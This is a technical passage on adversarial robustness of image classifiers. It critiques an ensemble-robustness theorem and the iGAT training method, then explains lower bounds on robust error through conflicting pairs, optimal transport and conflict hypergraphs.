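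The result therefore depends on how strictly we read the confidence condition. The proof assumes that every correct answer is confident. As written, Assumption 4.4 requires a confident correct answer only with probability p for each example, and leaves the network's behaviour in the remaining cases open. If the network answers without confidence in all those cases and gets both examples right, its expected error is only p instead of 1 − p. The ensemble's bound of 1 − 3p² is below p only if p is above about 0.434, so the paper's minimum of 0.425 is slightly too low under this reading.

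### What happens when an attacker moves the points

The errors in Theorem 4.1 are ordinary errors on the original examples, not robust errors. An attack can reverse which of the ensemble and the single network has the lower error.

Suppose the scores in the toy example change at a steady rate between 0.3 and 0.7 and stay level outside that range. With a budget of 0.1, the averaged ensemble's true-class scores fall no lower than 0.57 and 0.56, so it still gets both points right, while h⁰ still gets one wrong. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can push the ensemble's scores down to 0.47 and 0.46, and it gets both wrong. The confident h⁰ keeps a score of at least 0.74 on the first point and remains right about it. The robust error is then 1 for the ensemble and ½ for h⁰.

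The theorem's proof shows that every acceptable network gets at least half of the examples in ambiguous pairs wrong. This does not give a lower bound on the robust error of classifiers in general, because a steeper or less confident network can get all of them right. A bound that holds for every classifier requires pairs that an attacker can make identical.

### How well trained networks meet the conditions

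Deng and Mu report no experiment that measures error on A(D). Their checks of Assumption 4.4 use attacked CIFAR-10 images. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) against whole ensembles of eight networks and measured how often the individual networks still classified the altered images correctly. This rate ranged from 41.92% for ADP to 51.02% for CLDL with the additional training described below.

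All six ensembles in this test have shares above the corrected minimum of 1/3, and only ADP's is below 42.5%. But these shares are not the theorem's p. Two of them exceed 50%, which is impossible on ambiguous pairs for networks whose correct answers are all confident.

The same experiment gives less favourable results for confidence. Depending on the ensemble, 20% to 50% of the correct answers scored below 0.5, but the condition requires a score above 0.5 whatever the value of J. Multiplying the share of correct answers by the share of those above a given score shows how often the networks were both right and confident. Deng and Mu give the figures for this calculation for three ensembles, all trained with their own method, iGAT.

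| Ensemble | Right | Right with a score of at least 0.5 | At least 0.6 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP with iGAT | 46% | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 48% | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| CLDL with iGAT | 51% | 26% | 19% | 5% |

The condition requires a score of 0.6 at J = 10 and 0.83 at J = 3, and none of the three ensembles reaches 1/3 at either value. DVERGE could do so with a larger J, but the theorem would then cover only closer pairs. The networks might be more confident on unaltered ambiguous pairs than on images an attack has chosen to confuse them, but we can't tell without measurements on A(D).

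The spread condition also holds only some of the time. When a network misclassified an attacked image, it gave the true class at least the minimum score that the condition implies in 69% to 81% of cases. On images that the ensemble misclassified, the highest true-class score among its eight networks averaged only 0.23 to 0.29. So usually no network gave the true class a high enough score to offset the others' errors.

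### iGAT

Deng and Mu used the theorem as a guide for a training method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT). It starts from an ensemble that another defence has already trained and adds three steps:

1. Attack the ensemble as a whole to produce altered training images.
2. For each altured image, rank the networks by their score for the true class and pick one at random to train on it, with the chance halving at each step down the ranking. In an ensemble of eight, the top network receives the image about half the time and the bottom one about once in 255 times.
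3. Whenever the ensemble is wrong, penalize the highest score that any of its networks gives to any class.

The ranking rule mostly trains each network on images it already handles relatively well. This should make at least one network confidently right about each hard image, as the theorem requires. Deng and Mu intend the penalty to restrain confident mistakes. But the printed formula includes the true class, so it also penalizes a network that is confidently right when the rest of the ensemble outweighs it.

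They applied iGAT to ADP and three other defences. CLDL rewards networks for differing in both their predictions and their loss gradients. DVERGE trains each network on inputs that expose the weaknesses of the others. SoE trains networks to specialize, so that the ensemble can use the most confident network's prediction. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the average combiner.

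| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with iGAT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.53% | 40.36% | 17.37% | 17.88% |
| DVERGE | 39.20% | 39.48% | 17.27% | 18.59% |
| SoE | 32.68% | 34.50% | 15.90% | 16.16% |
| CLDL | 37.04% | 37.14% | 15.52% | 14.36% |

ADP gained almost five percentage points on CIFAR-10, but most other changes were small, and CLDL lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). The paper's headline figure of "up to 17%" is a relative improvement, based on ADP's accuracy rising from 39.63% to 46.27% under PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The average combiner beat the max combiner in every AutoAttack comparison, although the theorem supports the max combiner more strongly for many classes.

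Deng and Mu also changed one part of the method at a time, using ADP on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack. The full method reached 46.25% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 44.21% when the top-ranked network always received the image, to 42.60% when the choice was random, and to 41.31% when the rule favoured the lowest-ranked networks. Removing the penalty reduced accuracy to 42.32%.

Even the reversed rule improved on ADP without iGAT, which had 39.63%. Random assignment kept nearly half of the total gain, so much of that gain probably comes from extra training on attacked images and from the penalty. Specialization accounts for the other three or four points. This supports the theorem's underlying idea that networks should be strong on different examples, but it isn't evidence about ambiguous pairs.

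Another experiment compared the ADP ensemble trained with iGAT to a single ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. Under PGD, the ensemble had 46.25% accuracy and the single network 38.33%, even though the ensemble was only about a fifth of the size. Because the two models differ in architecture and training method as well as in the number of networks, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of combining networks. The theorem covers two MLPs, whereas these ensembles contain eight convolutional networks. Deng and Mu list the extension to more networks and other architectures as future work.

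### How far to trust the accuracies

Ensembles are unusually hard to attack properly, so their measured robust accuracy can be too high. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found in *MORA* that leading attacks substantially overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences, including ADP and DVERGE. Gradient-based attacks follow the slope of the ensemble's loss. Averaging the networks' probabilities can leave that slope nearly flat, and defences that make the networks' gradients point in different directions can cause those gradients to cancel out. The attack then makes little progress even when a successful alteration exists.

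Yu and colleagues also found that an attacker can fool an ensemble while most of its networks remain correct. Their attack exploits this by continually adjusting the weight it gives each network's gradient. Deng and Mu's paper appeared a year later but does not test against this attack. AutoAttack has one component that needs no gradients, which offers some protection against the problem. The accuracies in the table above are still best read as upper limits, and a gain of a few tenths of a point could mean that the attack's search is harder rather than that the ensemble is more robust.

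These results are also from 2023 and use small networks, and they are well below what larger models have reached. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports accuracy under AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that lowers it. In April 2026, its highest CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a single network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. MeanSparse, a modified version of a network from the same work, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure Bunzel gives for the best model, but an attack that handles the modification better reduces this to 73.10%. The lowest measured robust error on CIFAR-10 is therefore 26.29%, rather than the 24.72% that Bunzel's figure implies.

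The 98 models in Bunzel's survey have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The ADP ensemble with iGAT reaches 40.36%, which would place it between 85th and 86th on the leaderboard. A single ResNet-18 on the leaderboard reaches 52.48% without extra training data, so training one network better can matter more than adding networks.

Single networks hold the top five places. The two ensembles in the top ten have robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%, and their accuracies on unaltered images, 95.19% and 95.23%, are the highest on the list. MixedNUTS, the more robust of the two, combines a robust network with a non-robust one, so its members have different roles from those in Theorem 4.1.

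### Later ensemble theory

More recent work gives ensembles a firmer theoretical basis without using ambiguous pairs. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. If an attack fools the model in use, the operator can switch to a model in the set that resists it. Diversity makes such a replacement easier to find, but releasing more models also reveals more about the training data. Switching helps against an attack built for the old model, but robust error is a harder test because the attacker may adapt to whichever classifier is running.

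*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) bounds the robust error of a majority vote over two-class predictors. The predictors come from a class with VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that predictors in the class can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that for some classes with d = 1, no learning method that outputs a single predictor from the class can reliably achieve low robust error. Montasser's method instead draws many random samples from the training data, finds a predictor with the lowest robust error on each, and takes a majority vote. If some predictor in the class has zero robust error, then with high probability the vote's robust error shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of training examples.

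The vote works because different alterations fool different predictors. Suppose an attacker can turn an image into three altered versions, each of which fools a different one of three predictors. Each predictor alone has a robust error of 1 on this image, since the attacker can choose the version that fools it. The vote has a robust error of 0, since the other two predictors are correct on every version. As in Theorem 4.1, the gain depends on the predictors making different mistakes. But Montasser's attacker responds to the finished ensemble, and the predictors do not have to be smooth or confident.

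Two predictors are generally not enough for this. The number that Montasser's method trains grows with the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of predictors for which every combination of answers occurs on some input. For some classes d* is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 63 when d = 5. Montasser proves that on such classes, any learner that trains fewer than d* predictors in this way can have a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time, however many training examples it has.

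These guarantees concern what a learner can find, and they assume that the class contains a predictor with zero robust error. When it doesn't, a more elaborate vote still approaches the lowest robust error in the class as the training data grows. The data and the attacker's budget limit how low that error can be.

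## Pairs that an attacker can make identical

Combining networks doesn't help when an attacker can turn a cat image and a dog image into the same input. Two examples (x, y) and (x′, y′) form a conflicting pair if they have different labels and overlapping neighbourhoods:

y ≠ y′

B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅

The attacker can turn both examples into any input z in the overlap, and any class a classifier gives z is wrong for at least one of them. Bhagoji and colleagues call such examples adversarially indistinguishable. Answering at random doesn't reduce the expected number of errors below one per pair. If a classifier calls z a cat with probability q, it is wrong about the cat with probability 1 − q and about the dog with probability at least q, and these probabilities add up to at least 1.

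### The 2ε rule

If an attacker can move each example by at most ε in some norm, two differently labelled examples x and x′ conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart. If some z lies within ε of both, they are at most 2ε apart by the triangle inequality. Conversely, if they are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint (x + x′)/2 lies within ε of each. The midpoint of two images is a valid image, since each of its brightness values lies between the two original values. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, two images with different labels therefore conflict if they differ by at most 16/255 in each of their 3,072 brightness values.

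The rule fails where midpoints don't exist. Suppose an input is a single yes-or-no answer, stored as 1 or 0, and the budget ε is 0.5. The two answers are exactly 2ε apart, but the attacker can't submit 0.5 and so can't change either answer. In such cases, the test is whether the two neighbourhoods overlap. The overlap definition also covers attacks that no norm describes. For example, an attacker who may blank out any ten pixels can make two images identical if they differ in at most ten pixels.

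### How conflicting pairs differ from ambiguous pairs

Ambiguous pairs, as Deng and Mu define them, also consist of close examples with different labels. Almost everything else about the two notions differs.

| | Ambiguous pair | Conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | 1/(J × L), in ℓ2 | 2ε, in the attacker's norm |
| What sets that distance | The smoothness of a family of networks and the analyst's choice of J | The attacker's budget |
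| Which classifiers must err | Smooth ones whose correct answers are confident | All of them |
| When they err | On the original examples | Under attack |
| Effect of combining two networks | Can correct both examples | Cannot prevent the error |

A pair can be ambiguous without conflicting, or the reverse. With J = 3, the cat at position 0 and the dog at 0.4 are ambiguous for networks with L = 0.5. They do not conflict at a budget of 0.1, and a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.2 gets both animals right whatever the attacker does. For networks with L = 1, the same pair is not ambiguous, but it conflicts at a budget of 0.2.

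The two notions can differ even more when they use different norms. Two CIFAR-10 images that conflict at 8/255 in ℓ∞ can be as much as 16/255 × √3072, or about 3.48, apart in ℓ2, which is roughly twice the highest illustrative threshold for ambiguous pairs, 1.76. Two images that differ in only one number, by 0.2, are just 0.2 apart in ℓ2 but don't conflict at 8/255, because the attacker can close a gap of at most 0.063 in any one number.

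Unlike ambiguity, conflicts don't change with training. They depend only on the data and on what the attacker may do.

### Counting the errors that conflicts force

Conflicting pairs can share examples, so ten pairs may force fewer than ten errors. To get a valid lower bound, we count the pairs in a matching, which is a set of conflicting pairs that have no examples in common. Each pair in a matching forces a separate error, so a matching of M pairs in a dataset of n examples forces a robust error of at least M/n.

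Here are two small datasets on a line, each with four examples of class a and four of class b. The budget is 0.1, so examples of different classes conflict when they are at most 0.2 apart.

| Dataset | Positions of a1, a2, a3, a4 | Positions of b1, b2, b3, b4 | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.2, 2, 3, 1.1 | a1-b1, a2-b1, a3-b1, a4-b4 |
| Couples | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 | a1-b1, a2-b2, a3-b3, a4-b4 |

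In the hub dataset, three of the conflicts share b1, and a matching can use only one of them. The largest matching has two pairs, for example a1-b1 and a4-b4, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 2/8, or 25%. A classifier that predicts label a below 1.5 and label b above it fails only on b1 and b4, so the minimum robust error is exactly 25%.

In the couples dataset, all four conflicts fit into one matching, and the minimum robust error is 4/8. A classifier that always predicts a achieves this minimum. The hub dataset also has four conflicting pairs, but the bound is twice as high in the couples dataset because its pairs share no examples. Counting the examples with at least one conflict would also give the wrong answer, since the hub dataset has six and the couples dataset has eight.

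### The transport theorem for two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues extend this count from finite datasets to probability distributions. They use optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Let the two classes be equally likely, and let moving probability from an example x of class a to an example x′ of class b cost

c(x, x′) = 0 if B(x) and B(x′) overlap, and 1 otherwise.

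A coupling is a plan that pairs all the probability of one class with all the probability of the other. Its cost is the average of c, which is simply the share of the probability that it pairs without a conflict. If C is the lowest cost of any coupling, then

minimum robust error = (1 − C)/2

In the hub dataset, a coupling can pair each a with a different b so that two of the four pairs conflict, so C = 0.5 and the formula gives a minimum of 25%. In the couples dataset, all four pairs conflict, so C = 0 and the minimum is 50%.

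One inequality is enough to show that no classifier can do better. For a classifier f, let r(x) be 1 if f gives the correct label everywhere in the neighbourhood of x, and 0 otherwise. Then for any x of class a and x′ of class b,

r(x) + r(x′) ≤ 1 + c(x, x′)

For a conflicting pair, the right-hand side is 1, and the inequality holds because f can be robustly correct on at most one of the two examples. For any other pair, the right-hand side is 2, so the inequality does not constrain f. Averaging both sides over a coupling turns the left-hand side into the sum of the robust accuracies on the two classes, which is 2(1 − R(f)), and the right-hand side into 1 plus the cost of the coupling. The coupling with the lowest cost, C, gives R(f) ≥ (1 − C)/2.

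The argument works for every coupling, so an algorithm that misses the best matching can only underestimate the minimum robust error. The bound also holds for any narrower set of classifiers, such as neural networks of a given size, though perhaps none of them reaches it.

### Why some classifier reaches the bound

For finite datasets, the theorem is essentially the König-Egerváry theorem from graph theory. The conflict graph has a point for each example and a line between each pair that conflicts. With two classes, the graph is bipartite, meaning its points fall into two groups and every line joins a point in one group to a point in the other. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. König and Egerváry proved that in a bipartite graph, the smallest vertex cover has exactly as many points as the largest matching has lines.

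To build the best classifier, we allow errors on the examples in a smallest vertex cover. No two of the remaining examples conflict, so the neighbourhoods of the remaining a's don't overlap those of the remaining b's. A classifier that predicts a throughout the neighbourhoods of the remaining a's and b everywhere else is robustly right on every remaining example. It fails on at most M examples, and by the matching argument no classifier can fail on fewer.

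The examples to give up can be found by following chains of conflicts:

1. Start with every a that the largest matching leaves out.
2. From each a reached so far, go to every b that conflicts with it, and from there to that b's partner in the matching. Repeat this until nothing new turns up.
3. Give up every b that the chains reached and every a that they did not.

In the hub dataset, the matching a1-b1, a4-b4 leaves a2 and a3 unmatched. Both conflict with b1, which is matched to a1, and a1 conflicts with nothing else. We therefore give up b1 and a4.

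The examples we give up always form a vertex cover. If an a is on a chain, every b it conflicts with is also on a chain, so we give up those b's. We give up every a that is not on a chain. We also give up exactly one example from each matched pair. If a chain reaches the pair's b, it goes on to the partner, so we give up the b and keep the partner. If no chain reaches the b, none reaches its partner, so we keep the b and give up the partner. A chain can never end at an unmatched b, because we could then swap the matched and unmatched lines along the chain to get a larger matching.

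Bhagoji and colleagues use the same kind of chains to prove the theorem for continuous distributions, with an optimal coupling in place of the matching. They require each example's neighbourhood to be closed and not to expand suddenly as the example moves. Both conditions hold for a budget in any norm. With three or more classes, the conflict graph need not be bipartite, so the largest matching may not give the exact minimum robust error.

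The classifier in this proof uses the labels of the same examples we test it on, so it may be useless on new data. Because a classifier can fit the accidents of a random sample, the sample's minimum robust error is on average no higher than that of the distribution it came from. The difference can be large. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the number of examples needed to estimate the transport cost accurately grows exponentially with the input dimension. A small sample of images may contain few conflicts even if the full distribution has many.

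### Two Gaussian classes

For some distributions we can work out the minimum exactly. Suppose the two classes are equally likely and follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ. Each input number has variance 1 and varies independently of the others, which makes the covariance matrix the identity. For an attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε no larger than the length of μ, Bhagoji and colleagues show that

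minimum robust error = Q(‖μ‖ − ε)

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If μ has length 2, the minimum rises with the budget as follows.

| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Minimum robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% |

The proof uses a classifier and an attack that give the same error. The classifier's boundary is halfway between the means, 2 away from each. With a budget of 1, the attacker succeeds on every example that is within 1 of the boundary or already on the wrong side, which happens with probability Q(1), or 15.9%. The attack moves every example a distance of 1 towards the other class. This leaves two Gaussians whose means are each 1 from the halfway point, and no classifier can separate them with an error below Q(1). In transport terms, C is 0.683, so the best coupling pairs 31.7% of each class with conflicting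 examples of the other.

The halfway boundary is the best choice at every budget here only because the attacker's norm matches the shape of the data. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by ε at once. This removes the difference between the classes in any feature where |μ_i| ≤ ε and reduces |μ_i| by ε in the others. The minimum robust error is Q of the length of the resulting mean vector. If μ has 400 features of 0.1 each, its length is still 2 and the minimum ordinary error is still 2.3%, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raises the minimum robust error to 50%.

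A mix of strong and weak features forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. Let μ have one feature of 1.6 and 144 features of 0.1, so its length is again 2, and let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.1.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker, uses all features | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Best against the attacker, uses only the strong feature | 5.5% | 6.7% |

The weak features carry information about the class, so a classifier that ignores them is less accurate. But once an attacker can erase these features, relying on them reduces accuracy even more.

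The best classifier can depend on the budget even in one dimension. *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (Pydi, 2022) solves the case of two Gaussians with the same mean and different spreads. Suppose both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Without an attacker, the best rule assigns an input to the wider class when it lies more than 1.36 from 0, and its error is 33.9%. At a budget of 0.5, this boundary moves out to 2.35 and the minimum robust error is 45.5%.

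### The same result in terms of sets and distributions

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, reached a similar theorem for attackers with a distance budget and gave a simpler proof. In his thesis, Pydi presents it using Strassen's theorem, which replaces the search for the cheapest coupling with a search for a set:

C = max over sets A of [ P_a(A) − P_b(A^2ε) ]

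Here P_a and P_b are the distributions of the two classes, and A^2ε contains every input within 2ε of A. If a group of a's is larger than the group of b's within 2ε of it, some of those a's cannot be paired with a conflicting b. In the hub dataset, a1, a2 and a3 make up 3/4 of their class, but the only b within 2ε of them is b1, which is 1/4 of the other class. The difference is 1/2, the same value of C as before. The best set also gives a classifier, which predicts a within 0.1 of these three examples and b elsewhere, and fails only on b1 and a4.

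Pydi and Jog also consider an attacker who replaces the whole distribution of each class without moving any probability further than ε. They prove that this attacker can cause exactly as much error as one who alters examples individually, so the minimum robust error can be read as an ordinary error. Frank (2024) states the result for two classes in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. The lowest robust error of any classifier equals the highest minimum ordinary error that such an attacker can cause, and some classifier and some pair of altered distributions attain this value.

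An attacker who commits to an attack before seeing the best classifier can therefore cause as much error as one who sees it first. In the hub dataset, the attacker can move a1 and b1 to their midpoint, do the same with a4 and b4, and leave the other examples alone. Any classifier then gets at least two of the eight wrong. The Gaussian attack, which shifts every example in the same way, works for the same reason. An attacker can cause more errors in a classifier that is not the best one by responding to its particular weaknesses.

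### Unequal classes and other attacks

The formula (1 − C)/2 assumes that the classes are equally common. Pydi extends it to unequal classes by leaving part of the more common class unpaired. The minimum robust error is then the largest amount of probability that we can pair up in conflicts, and for a finite dataset it is still M/n.

In one of Frank's examples, a rare class makes up 10% of the data and is spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, while the common class is spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. The classes don't overlap, so an ordinary error of zero is possible. At a budget of 0.125, however, every rare example conflicts with a common one 0.25 further out, and the common class is dense enough for each rare example to have its own partner. The minimum robust error is therefore 10%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the common class. Frank notes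 that predicting the rare class on any part of the interval from −0.125 to 0.125 gives the same robust error, because the attacker can still move every rare example out of that part.

Dohmatob's 2020 paper allows for any attack that we can describe by listing which inputs may replace which. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can turn one example into the other, and the result is an inequality:

minimum robust error ≥ (1 − C)/2

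The true minimum can be higher, because an attacker may be able to turn both examples into the same third input even when neither can be turned into the other. With a distance budget of ε, this happens, for example, when the two examples are 1.5ε apart. Dohmatob states that equality holds for distances with midpoints, but uses ε for both the budget and the largest distance within a pair. In the proof, each class moves by only half that distance, so the largest distance should be 2ε for a budget of ε. The printed bounds are still valid, but lower than they need to be.

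The same paper derives bounds from rough facts about the data, without searching for a coupling. Suppose the centres of the two classes are 1 apart and at most 5% of each class lies further than 1 from its centre. However we pair the classes, at least 90% of the pairs consist of two examples within 1 of their centres, so the examples in each of these pairs are at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 apart. All of these pairs conflict at a budget of 1.5. So C is at most 0.1, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 45%.

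Pydi's thesis also contains a bound that uses only the average distance W between paired examples. At most a fraction W/(2ε) of the pairs can be more than 2ε apart, so the minimum robust error is at least (1 − W/(2ε))/2. With W = 1 and a budget of ε = 2, this is 37.5%. Pydi considers such bounds often too loose to use in practice, since an average distance gives little information about how many pairs are close enough to conflict.

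### Bounds that start from ordinary error

A different family of results begins with the mistakes that a classifier already makes and shows that most examples lie close to one of them. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proves such a result for distributions that concentrate in the way that Gaussians do. Let σ be the noise level of a class, and let e be the classifier's ordinary error on that class. Once the budget exceeds the critical value

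ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/e))

the classifier's robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). With σ = 1 and an ordinary error of 1%, the critical value is 3.03, and at a budget of 5 the robust accuracy is at most 14.5%.

This formula involves only one class, so the result depends on how close that class's examples are to the region that the classifier gets wrong, not on conflicts between examples. If the ordinary error is zero, the critical value is infinite and the result gives no bound. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their own theorem still applies in that case and doesn't require the budget to exceed a critical value. On the couples dataset, an extreme example, a classifier can have no ordinary error but must have a robust error of at least 50%.

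Bounds based on ordinary error can also be much higher than the minimum robust error, because they apply only to some classifiers. Dohmatob describes a problem from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues in which one feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 70% of the time. Many other features each have a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label, and a variance of 1. Each of these is a very weak predictor by itself, but averaging enough of them identifies the label almost perfectly. Any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 2.3% against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η.

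The minimum robust error in this problem is 30%. If η is small, the attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is wrong 30% of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can shift each weak feature by η and give the weak features the same distribution in both classes. The transport theorem gives the same minimum. After the attack, only the strong feature distinguishes the classes, so the best coupling pairs 60% of their probability in conflicts. The other 40% is not in conflict, and the minimum error is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 30%.

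## Conflicts among more than two classes

With two classes, the conflicting pairs alone determine the minimum robust error, because the largest matching has as many pairs as the smallest vertex cover has examples. This equality can fail with three classes. If a cat, a dog and a bird each conflict with the other two, a matching can contain only one pair, so it shows only that every classifier errs on at least one of the three. But a classifier that predicts exactly one class for each input can be robustly right about at most one of them, so it errs on at least two.

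Answering at random can lower robust error when there are more than two classes, though not when there are only two. With three conflicting examples, this depends on whether all three neighbourhoods share a point or overlap only in pairs, which a list of conflicting pairs doesn't always show.

### Three examples with equal weights

Suppose first that the neighbourhoods overlap only in pairs. Where the cat's neighbourhood overlaps the dog's, a randomised classifier can answer "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and it can treat the other two overlaps the same way. The classifier is then right with probability at least 1/2 wherever the attacker moves an animal, so its expected robust error is 1/2.

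Let q be the lowest probability that a classifier gives the correct answer anywhere in an animal's neighbourhood. At an input that both the cat and the dog can reach, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" add up to at most 1, so q_cat + q_dog ≤ 1. The same holds for the other two pairs of animals. Adding the three inequalities shows that no classifier can achieve an average q above 1/2.

If all three neighbourhoods share a point, the probabilities of the three answers at that point sum to at most 1, so q_cat + q_dog + q_bird ≤ 1. The average is therefore at most 1/3, and the error is at least 2/3. Always answering "cat" gives an error of exactly 2/3.

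| Overlaps | Bound from the largest matching | Best randomised classifier | Best deterministic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in pairs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| All three share a point | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The gain from randomising is calculated for an attacker who knows the probabilities but can't predict the draw, and who gets one attempt per example. An attacker who can resubmit the same image until the classifier errs will eventually succeed. Ordinary networks are deterministic, so the last column applies to them.

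### The conflict hypergraph

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, replace the conflict graph with a conflict hypergraph, whose edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two examples. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if their labels are all different and at least one point lies in all their neighbourhoods. Each example on its own is also a hyperedge, as is every non-empty subset of a hyperedge.

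Let p_v be the weight of example v, which is 1/n in a dataset of n examples, and let q_v be the lowest probability of the correct answer anywhere in its neighbourhood. Then

minimum robust error = 1 − max over q of Σ p_v q_v

subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every example, and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the examples in each hyperedge.

This is a linear program, since both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are linear, and standard software can solve it. As with the three animals, the constraints are necessary because all the examples in a hyperedge can reach a common point, where the probabilities of their labels can't add up to more than 1.

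The constraints are also sufficient, because any q that satisfies them defines a classifier. At each input z, the classifier assigns each class a probability equal to the highest q_v among the examples of that class that can reach z, or 0 if there are none. The examples that supply these values have different labels and can all reach z, so they form a hyperedge and their values sum to at most 1. Any remaining probability can go to an arbitrary class.

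With two classes, some optimal solution sets every q_v to 0 or 1, so a deterministic classifier achieves the minimum. With more classes, the optimal solution may require fractional values. The best deterministic classifier then corresponds to the heaviest set of examples with no conflicts among them, and finding this set is NP-hard. The linear program's value is still a lower bound on the robust error of deterministic classifiers, though they may not achieve it.

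### The dual program as an attack

Every solvable linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each hyperedge e a weight w_e:

minimize Σ w_e, subject to w_e ≥ 0 and, for each example v, a total weight of at least p_v on the hyperedges that contain v.

Dai and colleagues interpret the solution as an attacker's strategy. For each hyperedge e, the attacker picks a point that all the examples in e can reach. If the weights of the hyperedges containing v add up to exactly p_v, the attacker moves v to the point for e with probability w_e/p_v. Each class in e therefore contributes probability w_e at that point, and the classifier's answer there can be correct for only one class. The robust accuracy is therefore at most Σ w_e.

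When the neighbourhoods of the three equally likely animals overlap only in pairs, the best attack moves each animal to each of its two overlaps half the time. Each overlap then receives a probability of 1/6 from each of its two animals. The classifier can be right about only one of them, so its accuracy is at most 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. When all three neighbourhoods share a point, the best attack moves every animal there, and the accuracy is at most 1/3.

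Unequal weights can make the common point irrelevant. If the cat has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, always answering "cat" gives the minimum error of 0.4, whether or not the three share a point. For general weights p_u, p_v and p_w, the highest success probability is max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2) with overlaps only in pairs, and max(p_u, p_v, p_w) with a common point. Dai and colleagues give these expressions as losses, but the loss is 1 minus each of them. With equal weights, the mistake doesn't change the loss for overlaps only in pairs, which is 1/2 either way, but it gives 1/3 instead of 2/3 for a common point.

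### When overlapping pairs share a point

With an ℓ2 budget of ε, a set of examples shares a reachable point exactly when a ball of radius ε can contain them all, and the centre of that ball is a shared point. Three examples at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε conflict in pairs, because 1.9ε is less than 2ε. But the smallest ball containing all three has a radius of 1.9ε/√3, or about 1.10ε, so the three share no reachable point. The same is true of any equilateral triangle whose sides are more than about 1.73ε and at most 2ε.

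In an obtuse triangle, the longest side is the diameter of the smallest enclosing ball, so the three examples share a point whenever the two furthest apart conflict. Larger sets must be closer together. Ten equidistant examples share a point only if they are at most about 1.49ε apart. By Jung's theorem on enclosing balls, any set of examples within √2 × ε (about 1.41ε) of one another shares a point.

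Dai and colleagues test for a common point using only the distances between examples. Let D be the matrix of squared distances and **1** a list of ones. If D is invertible, the sphere through all the examples has a radius r given by

r² = 1 / (2 × **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1**)

If the centre lies within the shape the examples span, r is also the radius of the smallest enclosing ball, and the examples form a hyperedge when r ≤ ε. For the equilateral triangle, the formula gives r² = (1.9ε)²/3, as above. So the exact distances between pairs are enough to find every hyperedge, although a list of the conflicting pairs is not.

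With an ℓ∞ budget, the conflicting pairs determine all the larger conflicts. Each neighbourhood is a box, which allows an interval of values for each input number. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap for every input number. If every two intervals in a set overlap, they all share a point, because the highest lower end can't lie above the lowest upper end. Choosing such a shared value for each input number gives a point in all the boxes. The hyperedges are therefore exactly the sets of differently labelled examples that all conflict with one another.

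Under ℓ∞, three mutually conflicting examples always have a minimum error of 2/3, but the pair constraints q_u + q_v ≤ 1 alone would give 1/2. The program therefore still needs the constraint for the triple, although the list of pairs is enough to find it.

Randomising can still help under ℓ∞. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and five examples lie at (0, 0), (0.9, 0), (1.5, 0.9), (0.6, 1.5) and (−0.3, 0.8), labelled cat, dog, cat, dog and bird in that order. The examples form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can robustly classify at most two of the five correctly, so its error is at least 3/5, while a randomised one can reach 1/2. The largest matching gives a lower bound of only 2/5.

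### Cheaper bounds

The full linear program can be far too large to solve. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, which gives about 10³⁷ sets that could be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore study several bounds that need less computation.

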